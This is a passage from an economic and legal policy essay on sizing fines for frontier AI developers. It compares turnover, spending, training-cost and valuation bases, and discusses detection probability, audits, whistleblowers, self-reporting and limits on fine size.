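The lag is less serious if the preceding year means the year before the decision, as it does in EU antitrust cases. If a breach in 2026 led to a fine in 2028, the ceiling would then be based on 2027 turnover. A growing developer that thinks ahead would expect that larger figure, so delay partly solves the problem. But the ceiling for such a developer is lowest when the regulator acts quickly, as a safety breach calls for. For a company in decline, a slow case lowers the ceiling.

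The size of the lag follows from the growth rate. If revenue multiplies by G each year at a steady pace, then

turnover of the last twelve months / current annual rate = (1 − 1/G) / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. The preceding financial year gives the same ratio on the first day of a new year. By the last day of that year, the ratio has fallen by a further factor of G.

| Revenue growth per year | Last twelve months, as a share of the current rate | Preceding financial year, at its most out of date |
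|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 87% |
| Doubling | 72% | 36% |
| Tripling | 61% | 20% |
| Tenfold | 39% | 4% |

The choice of period hardly matters for an ordinary company, which is probably why EU lawmakers could copy the rule from privacy law without much thought. But if a company triples its sales every year, its turnover in the preceding financial year can be four-fifths lower than its current revenue.

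Using turnover from the last four full quarters before the decision removes most of this. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Subtracting the first three quarters of 2025 from the full year leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter, so revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 is about $35 billion. A 3% ceiling would be $1.06 billion, nearly eight times the figure under the AI Act's rule, but 3% of the current revenue rate would be twice as much.

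Turnover over a rolling twelve months is easy to measure for listed companies, which publish accounts every quarter. A private developer would have to give the regulator audited figures. Firms have little scope to manipulate the total, because delaying sales from one quarter to the next lowers it only briefly. To stop a firm from waiting for a bad year, the law could use the highest twelve-month total between the start of the breach and the decision.

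A developer has more discretion over how it reports sales made through other companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of what customers paid, a developer with that share of marketplace sales would report about a tenth less turnover by counting only the money it received. A statute can remove this discretion by counting the customer's full payment as turnover.

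As computing gets cheaper, AI developers' prices fall, which reduces turnover, but customers use the models more, which raises it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million, yet revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. If prices start to fall faster than use grows, turnover will shrink even as the models become more capable.

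### Developers that spend before they sell

Turnover is an even worse measure for a developer that has barely started selling. Dina's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $380 million in 2024, since it grew twelvefold to reach the 2025 total. Its operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, so it spent about $3.4 billion. A ceiling of 3% of turnover would have been about $11 million. The AI Act's fixed sum of €15 million, which applies when it is higher, would have been about half a percent of the year's spending. Anthropic would also have been below the $500 million revenue threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so their heavier duties would not have applied to it.

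A laboratory that sells nothing until it has built a very capable model could have zero turnover for years. It could still gain from skipping a test, because investors, like customers, pay for progress.

The FRONTIER Act tries to cover such companies by looking at spending as well as revenue. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, a developer counts as large only if it meets thresholds of $50 million in gross revenues and $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, tested on the first day of every month. A company with Anthropic's 2024 figures would have counted, provided that at least $1 billion of its spending over three years went on AI development. A developer that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not. But the bill doesn't define gross revenues. If interest counts, a laboratory with $2 billion of investors' money in the bank could pass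 the revenue threshold in three years by earning less than 1% a year.

A 36-month window is a sensible way to decide which companies are covered, because one bad year doesn't release a company from its duties. But it would be a poor base for a fine, because average revenue over the window can be far below current revenue. Anthropic's annual revenue averaged about $13 billion over the three years to September 2026, less than a fifth of its current annual rate.

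In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the company instead of the model. They propose rules for developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. In their view, much of what makes a developer dangerous or safe, such as how it handles secret algorithms and monitors insiders, isn't a property of any one model. They also argue that a threshold based on the computing power used in training misses strong models. They believe OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding, almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047.

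Their argument concerns who must obey the law and does not address the size of fines. Spending must be measured more precisely when it sets a threshold than when it sets a maximum fine. If duties begin at $1 billion, a company that spends $999 million escapes all of them, so it has a strong reason to stay just under the threshold. A maximum fine set as a percentage of spending has no such cutoff, and a developer that hides 5% of its spending lowers its maximum fine by 5%.

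### A percentage of development spending

If the 3% ceiling had applied to everything Anthropic spent in 2024, it would have been about $100 million instead of $11 million. For 2025, when operating expenses reached $12.65 billion, it would have been $380 million instead of $138 million. Only part of those expenses was for development, so a ceiling based on development spending alone would be lower.

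The FRONTIER Act's definition covers costs paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A company therefore can't shrink the figure by spreading the cost of a training run over five years. The definition also includes spending on failed runs and experiments.

It is hard to decide which spending counts as development, because the same chips train models and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 costs were $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Dina's report gives $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, about $500 million more than the two together. The sources may differ in what they count, and a regulator would also have to decide what to count when dealing with a company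 that wanted a low development figure.

A developer could lower its reported research spending by classifying some research as customer service. It could also move work to a contractor or a friendly partner, unless the law counts work done on its behalf. Auditors already test similar claims in countries that give tax credits for research, though there companies have a reason to overstate the figure. Using one audited figure for both tax credits and penalties would give a developer reasons to overstate it and to understate it, which would partly offset each other.

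Counting security and evaluation spending in the base slightly discourages that spending, because it raises the developer's maximum fine. At a 3% fine and a 10% chance of paying it, an extra dollar of safety spending adds 0.3 cents to the expected fine. Excluding safety spending would be worse, since companies would then relabel training as evaluation.

Computing gets cheaper every year, but developers have responded by buying far more of it. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A fine set as a percentage of spending would therefore have risen quickly at the leading companies. But followers can build last year's leading model for a fraction of its original cost, so they would face small fines for models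 that may be as dangerous as the original. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds have the same weakness, because officials can raise them for inflation but cannot lower them when dangerous models become cheaper to build.

### A percentage of training cost

California's SB 1047 would have capped the fine at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. This measure is appealing because it works for a laboratory with no sales and excludes the other businesses of a large group.

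The cost of one model is smaller than it looks, however. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research computing for other work, such as experiments, though three developers are thin evidence. Suppose a third of Anthropic's $4.1 billion went on final training runs, split equally among three models. Each would have cost about $460 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $46 million. Even at the 30% rate, the fine would have been only $137 million, less than the $200 million needed to deter a developer that saves $20 million by skipping a test.

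Outsiders can only estimate a model's cost from the number of operations:

chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and Epoch assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. At those rates, 10^26 operations on the chip Epoch uses as a standard would take between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the model cost between $160 million and $374 million, and the 10% fine would be between $16 million and $37 million.

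A regulator with access to the developer's logs would do much better, but it would still have to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list hard cases such as the computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. They warn that this uncertainty may encourage developers to keep models just below legal thresholds. A developer facing a fine would have a similar motive to understate a model's cost. A company that owns its chips has no invoice for the computing, so the law would need to value it at something like the average cloud price.

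The biggest problem with basing fines on training cost is that computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $168 million in five years, and the maximum first fine would drop from $100 million to $17 million. The fine would stay large only for developers that kept training bigger models. Some breaches, such as weak security against insiders, also don't involve a particular model, so there is no training cost on which to base a fine.

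### A percentage of company value

The advantage of valuation is that it reflects the profits investors expect, so it gives a laboratory without sales a large base, and a successful shortcut raises it. But valuation is unstable. A funding round early in 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and another valued it at $965 billion a few months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

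Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. A fine of 1% of the company's value would have fallen by about $2.6 billion between the open and the close. A fine based on market value would also rise and fall with the wider market, and American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

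Averaging the share price over several months would smooth out its swings. It wouldn't help with private companies, whose valuations are based on the price the last investors paid, sometimes for shares with better terms than everyone else's. News of a violation could also push the share price down and shrink the fine for the worst breaches, unless the law used the price from before the news. A laboratory inside a larger group has no share price of its own. A fine paid in shares would at least not require the regulator to value the company.

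### Laboratories inside larger groups

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025. The last three belong to groups whose main business is advertising or rockets. Under the EU's undertaking rule, the penalty base for such a laboratory is normally the whole group's turnover.

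Under a 3% ceiling, a group with $400 billion in sales faces a maximum fine of $12 billion, while Anthropic's maximum on its 2025 turnover is $138 million. Yet the group's AI laboratory and Anthropic might skip the same test and save the same amount. The gap is partly justified when the group puts a new model into its main products, because a head start then helps sales far beyond the AI business. Turnover makes less sense as a measure for SpaceX, which also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, because its maximum fine rises as those rivals grow and pay it more rent.

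An investor's turnover doesn't count toward the ceiling unless the investor controls the developer. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but special shares leave its seven cofounders in charge, so an authority would have trouble showing that either investor decisively influences it. The ceiling would therefore depend on Anthropic's turnover alone. A group that wants a smaller ceiling could hold a minority stake in a laboratory and buy its models instead of owning it.

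The FRONTIER Act adds the figures of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company linked by control "through an intermediary". Most American definitions use "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. A court would probably read the clause more broadly, but adding "directly" would remove the doubt.

A narrower base would count only sales of the model involved, as EU antitrust law counts only affected sales. Developers could often calculate it, because they bill by use. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. But a model inside a free search engine has no separate sales, and a model used only for the developer's own research has no sales.

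Development spending treats laboratories more evenly. If one inside a group and an independent one each spend $10 billion a year, a 3% ceiling is $300 million for both. A drafter could combine it with turnover:

ceiling = the higher of a × T and b × D

where T is the highest twelve-month turnover since the breach began, D is the highest twelve-month spending on AI development, and a and b are percentages. Turnover would set the ceiling for a developer with large sales, and spending would set it for one that has hardly any. A drafter who thought a conglomerate's ceiling too high could limit T to sales of products that use the developer's models. That would leave the regulator arguing with the company over which products those are, and over what the group charges its own laboratory for computing.

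## How should low odds of detection change the fine?

Whatever a law bases its fines on, the fines have to make up for the violations that nobody catches. The break-even formula does this by dividing the firm's gain by p, the probability of detection. Errors in p matter most when p is small. If a drafter assumes that p is 50% when it is really 47%, the fine is 6% too low. The same three-point error makes the fine 60% too low if the drafter assumes 5% and p is really 2%.

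Peru's competition authority, Indecopi, sets cartel fines this way. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, traced the detection probabilities it has used. In early decisions, Indecopi assumed anything from 30% to 100%. Guidelines in 2013 recommended 41% to 60%, a decision in 2017 widened the range to 15% to 60%, and a decree in 2021 set it at 26% to 54%. For a cartel that gained $10 million, the current range allows fines from $18.5 million to $38.5 million. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of where any of the ranges came from.

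### What researchers know about detection

Researchers struggle to estimate p, the chance of detection, because they see only the violations that were caught. For cartels, economists have estimated it from how long the caught ones lasted. If the authorities have the same chance of ending each cartel in any year, the average cartel's life in years is one divided by that chance, so an average of six years implies about 17% a year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied this method to American convictions and estimated that the yearly chance was at most 13% to 17%. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, got 12.9% to 13.3% for cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. Galano and García Oré got 18% to 31% for Peru.

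But cartels also collapse on their own, for instance when market conditions change. In Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…* (2017), q is the yearly chance that the authorities catch an active cartel and k is the yearly chance that it collapses. A cartel survives the year with probability (1 − k)(1 − q). Only this product can be estimated from how long cartels last, so many pairs of k and q fit the data equally well. Each row below fits a cartel that has a 15% chance of ending in any year, if the authorities are as likely to catch it in the year it collapses as in any other.

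| Yearly chance of getting caught | Yearly chance of collapsing | Share of cartels ever caught | Break-even fine, as a multiple of the cartel's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | All | 1 |
| 5% | 10.5% | A third | 3 |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% | 15 |

The studies of cartel duration therefore give an upper bound on the chance of detection and do not show how many cartels escape. Many economists have nevertheless treated 15% as the chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei cite a paper that assumed this figure and argued that the best penalty was about three-quarters of what the EU's formula produces. Harrington admits he made the same mistake in earlier work.

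A yearly detection rate also has to be converted to the period over which the cartel made its gain. At 13% to 17% a year, the chance of getting caught within five years is 50% to 61%. In the earlier example of a five-year European cartel, the €270 million fine removed the gain only if that chance was at least 48% to 62%. Since the detection estimates are upper bounds, such a fine would at best have just deterred the cartel, even though it included a 50% increase for an earlier offence.

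*A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2013) estimates that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms that join cartels. It borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Firms caught more than once are treated like marked animals that are caught again.

In normal times, probably only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. This estimate, from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its client Enron failed in 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next Enron. Three times as much older fraud then came to light at these companies as at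 companies with other auditors, as Dyck explains in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Earlier research had found Andersen no laxer than its rivals, so the extra scrutiny probably explains the difference.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 45%, which gives multipliers between 2.2 and 4.2. These are minimums, because even the searchers of 2002 presumably missed some frauds. The estimate also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for misconduct serious enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission to publish an enforcement release. A discovered fraud doesn't always lead to a fine, so the p in the break-even formula is even lower.

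Enforcement can still deter cartels when detection rates are low. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi's *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* estimates that anti-cartel policy prevents about two-thirds of the harm that cartels would otherwise do, and at least half on conservative assumptions. The estimate uses cartels from times and places where they were legal to approximate a world without enforcement, so its accuracy depends on how good that approximation is.

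Violations of AI rules could easily be detected less often than cartels or fraud. Customers sometimes notice that prices have risen together, and shareholders notice when they lose money, but nobody outside the developer notices a skipped safety test.

### New York City's hiring law

The closest evidence on an AI law comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500.

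For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours. By November 2024 they had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

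Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these figures, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, believe its tool falls outside the law, or be breaking the law. The city keeps no public register of audits that would help outsiders tell which is true.

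Employers also avoid legal risk by not publishing an audit, since one that shows bias could help applicants or federal regulators sue them. *Null Compliance* points out that such a case can cost far more than the city's largest fine. Employers may therefore gain much more from not publishing than the price of an audit.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

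The detection probability is really a product:

p = chance of a check × chance that the check finds the violation × chance that a fine follows

If all 17 problems were real violations, the city's checks found about 6% of them. If the city checked a tenth of employers each year and fined every violation it found, the chance of a fine, p, would be about 0.6%. The break-even fine for an employer that saves $20,000 by skipping the audit would then be $3.4 million, six times the maximum for a year. If the city checked as carefully as the Comptroller's staff did, p would be 10% and the break-even fine would be $200,000, which the existing law allows. More careful checks would therefore raise the expected fine as much as a seventeenfold increase in the fine itself. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

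### Huge fines and rare checks

Raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, while inspections cost money, so Becker's analysis points to higher fines and fewer inspections. A $200 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs a violator $20 million on average. A $20 billion fine with a 0.1% chance costs the same on average and takes a hundredth of the inspections.

Few people judge a risk only by its average cost. Founders with most of their wealth in a small company would find a 0.1% chance of ruin far worse than its average cost, and they might give up useful work to avoid breaking a rule by accident. This concern is weaker for a listed company, whose shareholders own many other shares. The likelier problem there is that managers who have never seen anyone fined treat a 0.1% chance as zero.

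No firm can pay more than it owns, and judges may refuse to impose a fine they find disproportionate, as a German court did when it cut 1&1's fine by nine-tenths. If judges also demand stronger proof for larger fines, raising the fine lowers the chance that a firm will have to pay it. Suppose a regulator replaces a 10% chance of a $200 million fine with a 1% chance of a $2 billion fine, and judges uphold only a quarter of fines that large. The expected fine falls from $20 million to $5 million.

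Regulators also sometimes fine innocent firms, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how this affects the best penalty. Their model is about lenders and universities checking applicants' claims, but it carries over to regulators checking firms. An applicant tempted to lie responds only to the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so many checks with a mild penalty can deter lying as well as few checks with a harsh one. More checks cost more, but a harsher penalty does more harm to honest applicants who are wrongly flagged.

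Here is a version with fines. Let c be the cost of checking a developer, w the chance that a check on a compliant developer leads to a wrongful fine, and H the harm that such a fine does. The cost of enforcement for each compliant developer is

p × (c + w × H)

Suppose a check costs $1 million and always finds a real violation, but 1% of checks on compliant developers wrongly find one. Suppose also that a wrongful fine of $100 million does $100 million of harm, and that the harm quadruples each time the fine doubles. All four combinations below give an expected fine of $20 million, which equals what the developer saves by skipping the test.

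| Fine | Chance of a check | Cost of checks | Expected harm from wrongful fines | Total per compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 100% | $1 million | $40,000 | $1.04 million |
| $100 million | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $200 million | 10% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $2 billion | 1% | $10,000 | $4 million | $4.01 million |

The $100 million fine is the cheapest of all possible fines here, not just of these four. It stays the cheapest if the gain doubles to $40 million, and the regulator should respond by checking 40% of developers instead of 20%. The reason is that p has to equal g/F, which turns the cost into

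g × (c + w × H)/F

The gain g multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which fine F minimizes it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same in their model, where a larger gain from cheating calls for more detection but leaves the best penalty unchanged. In the example, this holds until the gain reaches $100 million. The regulator is then checking everybody, so the fine has to rise if the gain grows further.

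This result depends on the harm from a wrongful fine growing faster than the fine itself. If the harm only doubled when the fine rose from $100 million to $200 million, and so on in proportion, wH/F would be the same for every fine, and the largest fine would be cheapest, as in Becker's analysis. The harm probably does grow roughly in proportion for a company that can pay out of its cash reserves, but it grows much faster once a fine forces the company to close laboratories or go bankrupt. Appeals, which the model leaves out, would also undo some wrongful fines. The model is therefore a good reason not to threaten a small developer's survival, but a weak reason to avoid a $500 million fine on a company with $50 billion in sales.

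The penalty also depends on who sets it. In the model, an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of its false accusations chooses the harshest penalty and the fewest checks it can. A regulator with a small budget has much the same incentive.

### Audits and whistleblowers

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must explain each way the developer fell short. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

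Suppose the auditor would notice a skipped test half the time, and the authorities would otherwise have a 10% chance of finding it. The combined chance of detection is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%, and the break-even fine falls from $200 million to $36 million. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so the developer would save money by skipping the test even if the auditor always noticed.

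Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to look too hard. The Andersen episode suggests this could matter a lot, because companies in the study had auditors all along, yet about two-thirds of frauds stayed hidden until suspicion gave the new auditors, and everyone else, a strong reason to search. A legislature could give auditors more reason to search by having the state assign them or by fining those who miss an obvious breach.

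Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were not the main detectors. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or stood to receive a monetary reward.

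The Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against employees who disclose violations, and large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections limit what whistleblowers lose by reporting, but a reward would also give them an incentive to report. Rewards usually depend on the size of the fine, so small maximum fines weaken detection as well as punishment. A tenth of a $200 million fine is $20 million, enough to tempt almost any engineer. A tenth of a $1 million fine is $100,000, which may not make up for a damaged career.

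### Discounts for firms that confess

A regulator can also persuade firms to report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this in 1994, and *Null Compliance* draws on their work to explain why employers in New York might hide their audits. A firm comes forward only if reporting costs it less than keeping quiet. If r is the reduced fine for a firm that reports, it reports when

r < pF

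With a $200 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, r has to be below $20 million, a discount of more than 90%. In general the discount has to exceed 1 − p, so halving the fine attracts only firms that think they will probably get caught.

Too low a reduced fine creates a different problem, because developers could skip the test, report it and keep most of the saving. To prevent this, r has to be at least as large as the gain:

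g ≤ r < pF

With a $20 million gain and a $200 million fine, no value of r meets both limits. With a $300 million fine, r can be anything from $20 million to just under $30 million. If the regulator makes the developer run the test as a condition of the discount, it recovers most of the gain and can set r much lower.

Bad publicity makes self-reporting less attractive. Suppose that news of the violation would cost the developer $50 million in lost business, whether it reports or the regulator finds out. At a 10% chance of detection and a $200 million fine, keeping quiet costs $25 million on average, while reporting costs $50 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. With full immunity, reporting is less expensive than keeping quiet only if the chance of detection is above 20%, so discounts work best where detection is already fairly good. Keeping the reports confidential would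 help, but it would leave the public uninformed.

Competition authorities have tested this idea for decades through leniency programmes, which typically spare the first cartel member to confess. Peru introduced one in 1996, but nobody applied while prosecutors could still bring criminal charges against members who confessed. A 2008 law ended criminal liability for cartels. The first application came in 2012, and firms had filed 27 by 2022. The number filed each year stopped growing in 2019, and in 2020 Peru made cartels a crime again without protecting applicants. Galano and García Oré think that the threat of prosecution deterred firms from applying, although other factors may have contributed, especially since the first application came four years after the 2008 law.

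American evidence is less encouraging. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on cartel breakup. Harrington and Wei describe a mechanism that could explain this. Confessing means giving up future cartel profits, which only members of a working cartel still expect, so leniency may mostly uncover cartels that have already collapsed.

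Leniency also works partly because each cartel member worries that another will confess first. A developer that skipped a test on its own has no partners who might confess, but its employees, contractors or auditors could report it. For AI laws, whistleblower rules would therefore probably expose more violations than fine discounts for confessing would.

### Fines that discourage incident reports

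Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. Illinois shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident is not in itself a violation, but a report may reveal one, for example if the developer caused the incident by ignoring its own safety framework.

Suppose the underlying violation carries a fine of F, and failing to report adds a further fine of C. Reporting then costs F for certain, if the report reveals the violation, while keeping quiet costs p(F + C) on average. The developer reports only if

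C > F × (1 − p)/p

At a 10% detection probability, the fine for concealment has to be more than nine times the fine for the violation to make reporting cheaper than concealment. California's maximum is $1 million for each. At those maximums, a developer would pay $1 million if it reported the violation and an average of $200,000 if it concealed it.

A legislature could raise the fine for concealment or waive the fine for violations that a developer reports on time. A waiver is easier to pass, but a blanket one would also protect a developer that skipped a test on purpose and reported the resulting accident. A safer rule would waive fines only for honest mistakes and offer deliberate violators no more than the limited discount worked out above.

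### Who does the checking

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from frontier developers, request access to their models and evaluate them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received an information request from the Commission the next month. This small staff and a fine ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover are fairly close to Becker's combination of large fines and few checks.

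More staff would be cheap compared with the fines. Assuming each evaluator costs €150,000 a year, doubling the unit would cost €5.4 million a year. The maximum fine for a provider with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, so if the extra staff raised the chance of that fine from 10% to 12%, the provider's expected fine would rise by €12 million. Other providers' expected fines would rise too. Finding people who understand frontier models and will accept a public salary may be harder than finding the money.

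Illinois's emergency management agency can charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so enforcement doesn't rely on the legislature's budget each year. The fees don't depend on how many fines the state collects, so the agency has no financial reason to punish innocent firms. The fees can pay for more inspectors, but firms respond to how likely they think detection is, so the first few evaluations may deter more than a large staff that firms have never dealt with.

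## What limits how large a fine can be?

If a developer gains $2 billion by cutting a corner and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion to deter it. A legislature can set a fine that large, but whether the developer pays it depends on how much money it has and what the courts accept. Even a fine paid in full may be too small to stop a developer that is close to winning a very large prize.

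### A firm can lose only what it owns

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the threat of liability. Somebody with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000 in damages behaves as if the damages were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

Suppose an AI firm worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose at most the $20 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $200 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, and it would launch a product that earned it $600 million despite the $1 billion in expected harm. Liability may deter even less in practice, since a company that has just caused a disaster could be worth very little by the time the victims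 sue.

The problem is smaller if a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose a safety programme costs $150 million and halves the risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the firm must pay for any accident, the programme saves it 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the firm must pay only when it lacked the programme, buying it removes the whole expected loss of $200 million, so the firm does. A fine for skipping a test works the same way, because a firm avoids the whole fine by running the test. This is a good reason to fine the breach instead of waiting to sue over the accident.

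The firm's wealth also limits such a fine. If a firm is worth W and the chance of detection is p, no fine can deter a violation that gains the firm more than p × W. At a 10% chance of detection, that limit is $2 billion for the firm worth $20 billion. For a start-up worth $150 million, the limit is $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it saves by skipping the test. Ability to pay therefore limits fines mainly for small developers, whereas a catastrophe could cost more than almost any developer owns.

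A fine can't take more than a company is able to pay. Coffee (1981) called this limit the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn*, a law review article on punishing corporations. In his example, a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. With an 8% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company has. The threat of prison could still deter an individual who couldn't pay the fine, but a company can't be imprisoned.

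A fine does damage well before it reaches the limit. According to Coffee, a fine that threatens a company's solvency hurts shareholders first, then lenders, then workers laid off to save cash, and finally customers, if the company can raise its prices. A judge who foresees this may be reluctant to impose a heavy fine, especially once the company has told local politicians which plants it would close.

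Coffee's evidence for such reluctance is that courts had fined companies very little. In the American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and the largest, General Electric's, was less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year. Between 1967 and 1970, prosecutors recommended the $50,000 maximum in fewer than a third of the antitrust cases they won. These figures show that companies were treated leniently, but not that concern for bystanders was the reason, since no judge could have expected a $50,000 fine to close a General Electric factory. Judges could more plausibly worry about bystanders when fining an AI developer billions, because the fine could also hurt businesses that rely on the developer's model.

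### Saving the largest fine for the worst breach

The need to keep harsher punishment in reserve for worse violations also limits ordinary fines. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. He used the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to commit a lesser offense rather than a more serious one.

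Suppose a developer facing a deadline gains $30 million by shortening a required test and $40 million by skipping it. The regulator fines both breaches the legal maximum of $200 million, and the chance of detection is 10%, so either breach costs $20 million on average. The developer ends up $10 million ahead if it shortens the test and $20 million ahead if it skips it, so it skips the test. If the regulator cut the fine for a shortened test to $80 million, shortening would leave the developer $22 million ahead, and it would run at least part of the test.

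In general, a developer prefers the smaller breach if

F₂ − F₁ > (g₂ − g₁)/p

where g₁ and F₁ are the gain and fine for the smaller breach, and g₂ and F₂ those for the larger. Here the gap between the fines has to exceed $100 million. When the ceiling is too low to deter the worst breach, making room for that gap means punishing the lesser one more lightly.

The authorities can also create the gap by looking harder for serious breaches, as Stigler expected them to. If the regulator caught 20% of skipped tests, the $200 million fine would cost a firm $40 million on average for each one it skipped. That would cancel the entire gain from skipping, but shortening a test would still be profitable.

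How far fines should stay below the maximum depends on how violations are detected. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) distinguishes specific enforcement, which targets one kind of act, from general enforcement, which detects many kinds, as a police patrol does. With specific enforcement, the best sanction is extreme for every act under a wide range of assumptions. With general enforcement, it is low for minor acts, rises with the harm and is extreme only for the most harmful acts. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, also assume that the authorities monitor every act at the same rate, and conclude that some very minor acts should be legal. A yearly audit of all of a developer's safety work is close to general enforcement, so late paperwork should draw a much smaller fine than a skipped test.

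Further fines can't deter a firm that already owes everything it has. Suppose a developer with $450 million defies an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act and owes the maximum of $10 million a day. After 45 days it owes all of its money, so it couldn't pay any more for further days of defiance or for any other violation.

### What judges will allow

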